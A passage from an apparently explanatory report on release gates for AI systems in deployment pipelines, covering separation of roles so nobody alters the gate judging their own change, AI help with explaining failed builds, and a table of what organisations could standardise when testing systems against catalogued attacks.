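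This separation means that when a test is wrong, the developer has to wait for somebody else to correct it, and long waits will encourage people to look for a way around the gate. Even a company with three engineers can have one of them look after the gate for another's work, but a developer working alone needs outside help to get this protection.

AI can still help with failed builds. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (Chitraju and Pritom, 2026) reviews 21 studies of language models in software security, only two of which cover deployment. One of these tested a system on about 1.07 million pipeline runs at ByteDance and reported more than 98% precision in identifying the causes of failures. The shop could use a similar tool to explain why a build failed without letting it change the gate. For tools that also apply fixes, Chitraju and Pritom call for research on authorisation, human approval, audit records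 and rollback.

### What to standardise and what to leave open

Other organisations could use the same framework without copying the shop's numbers.

| Part of the framework | The same for everyone | Each organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Checks run at all six points | How many tests to run, and which minor changes can skip some |
| Attacks | Shared identifiers, with the catalogue's version | Which attacks matter for its system |
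| Result record | The fields, and a clear count of attempts and failures | How long a result stays valid |
| Thresholds | A written limit, set before the test | The limit itself |
| Failures | The meanings of "block", "hold" and "warn" | Which response each check triggers |
| Exceptions | A named signer, a limit on the harm and an automatic end date | Who can sign, and for how long |
| Roles | Nobody can alter the gate that judges their own change | Who owns each check |

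A hospital could use the same record for an assistant that changes patients' appointments but require an upper limit of 0.1%, while a recipe site might accept 5% and run far fewer tests. Both builds could earn a green badge, so the badge should link to the record, where a buyer can see the limit and the number of tests run.
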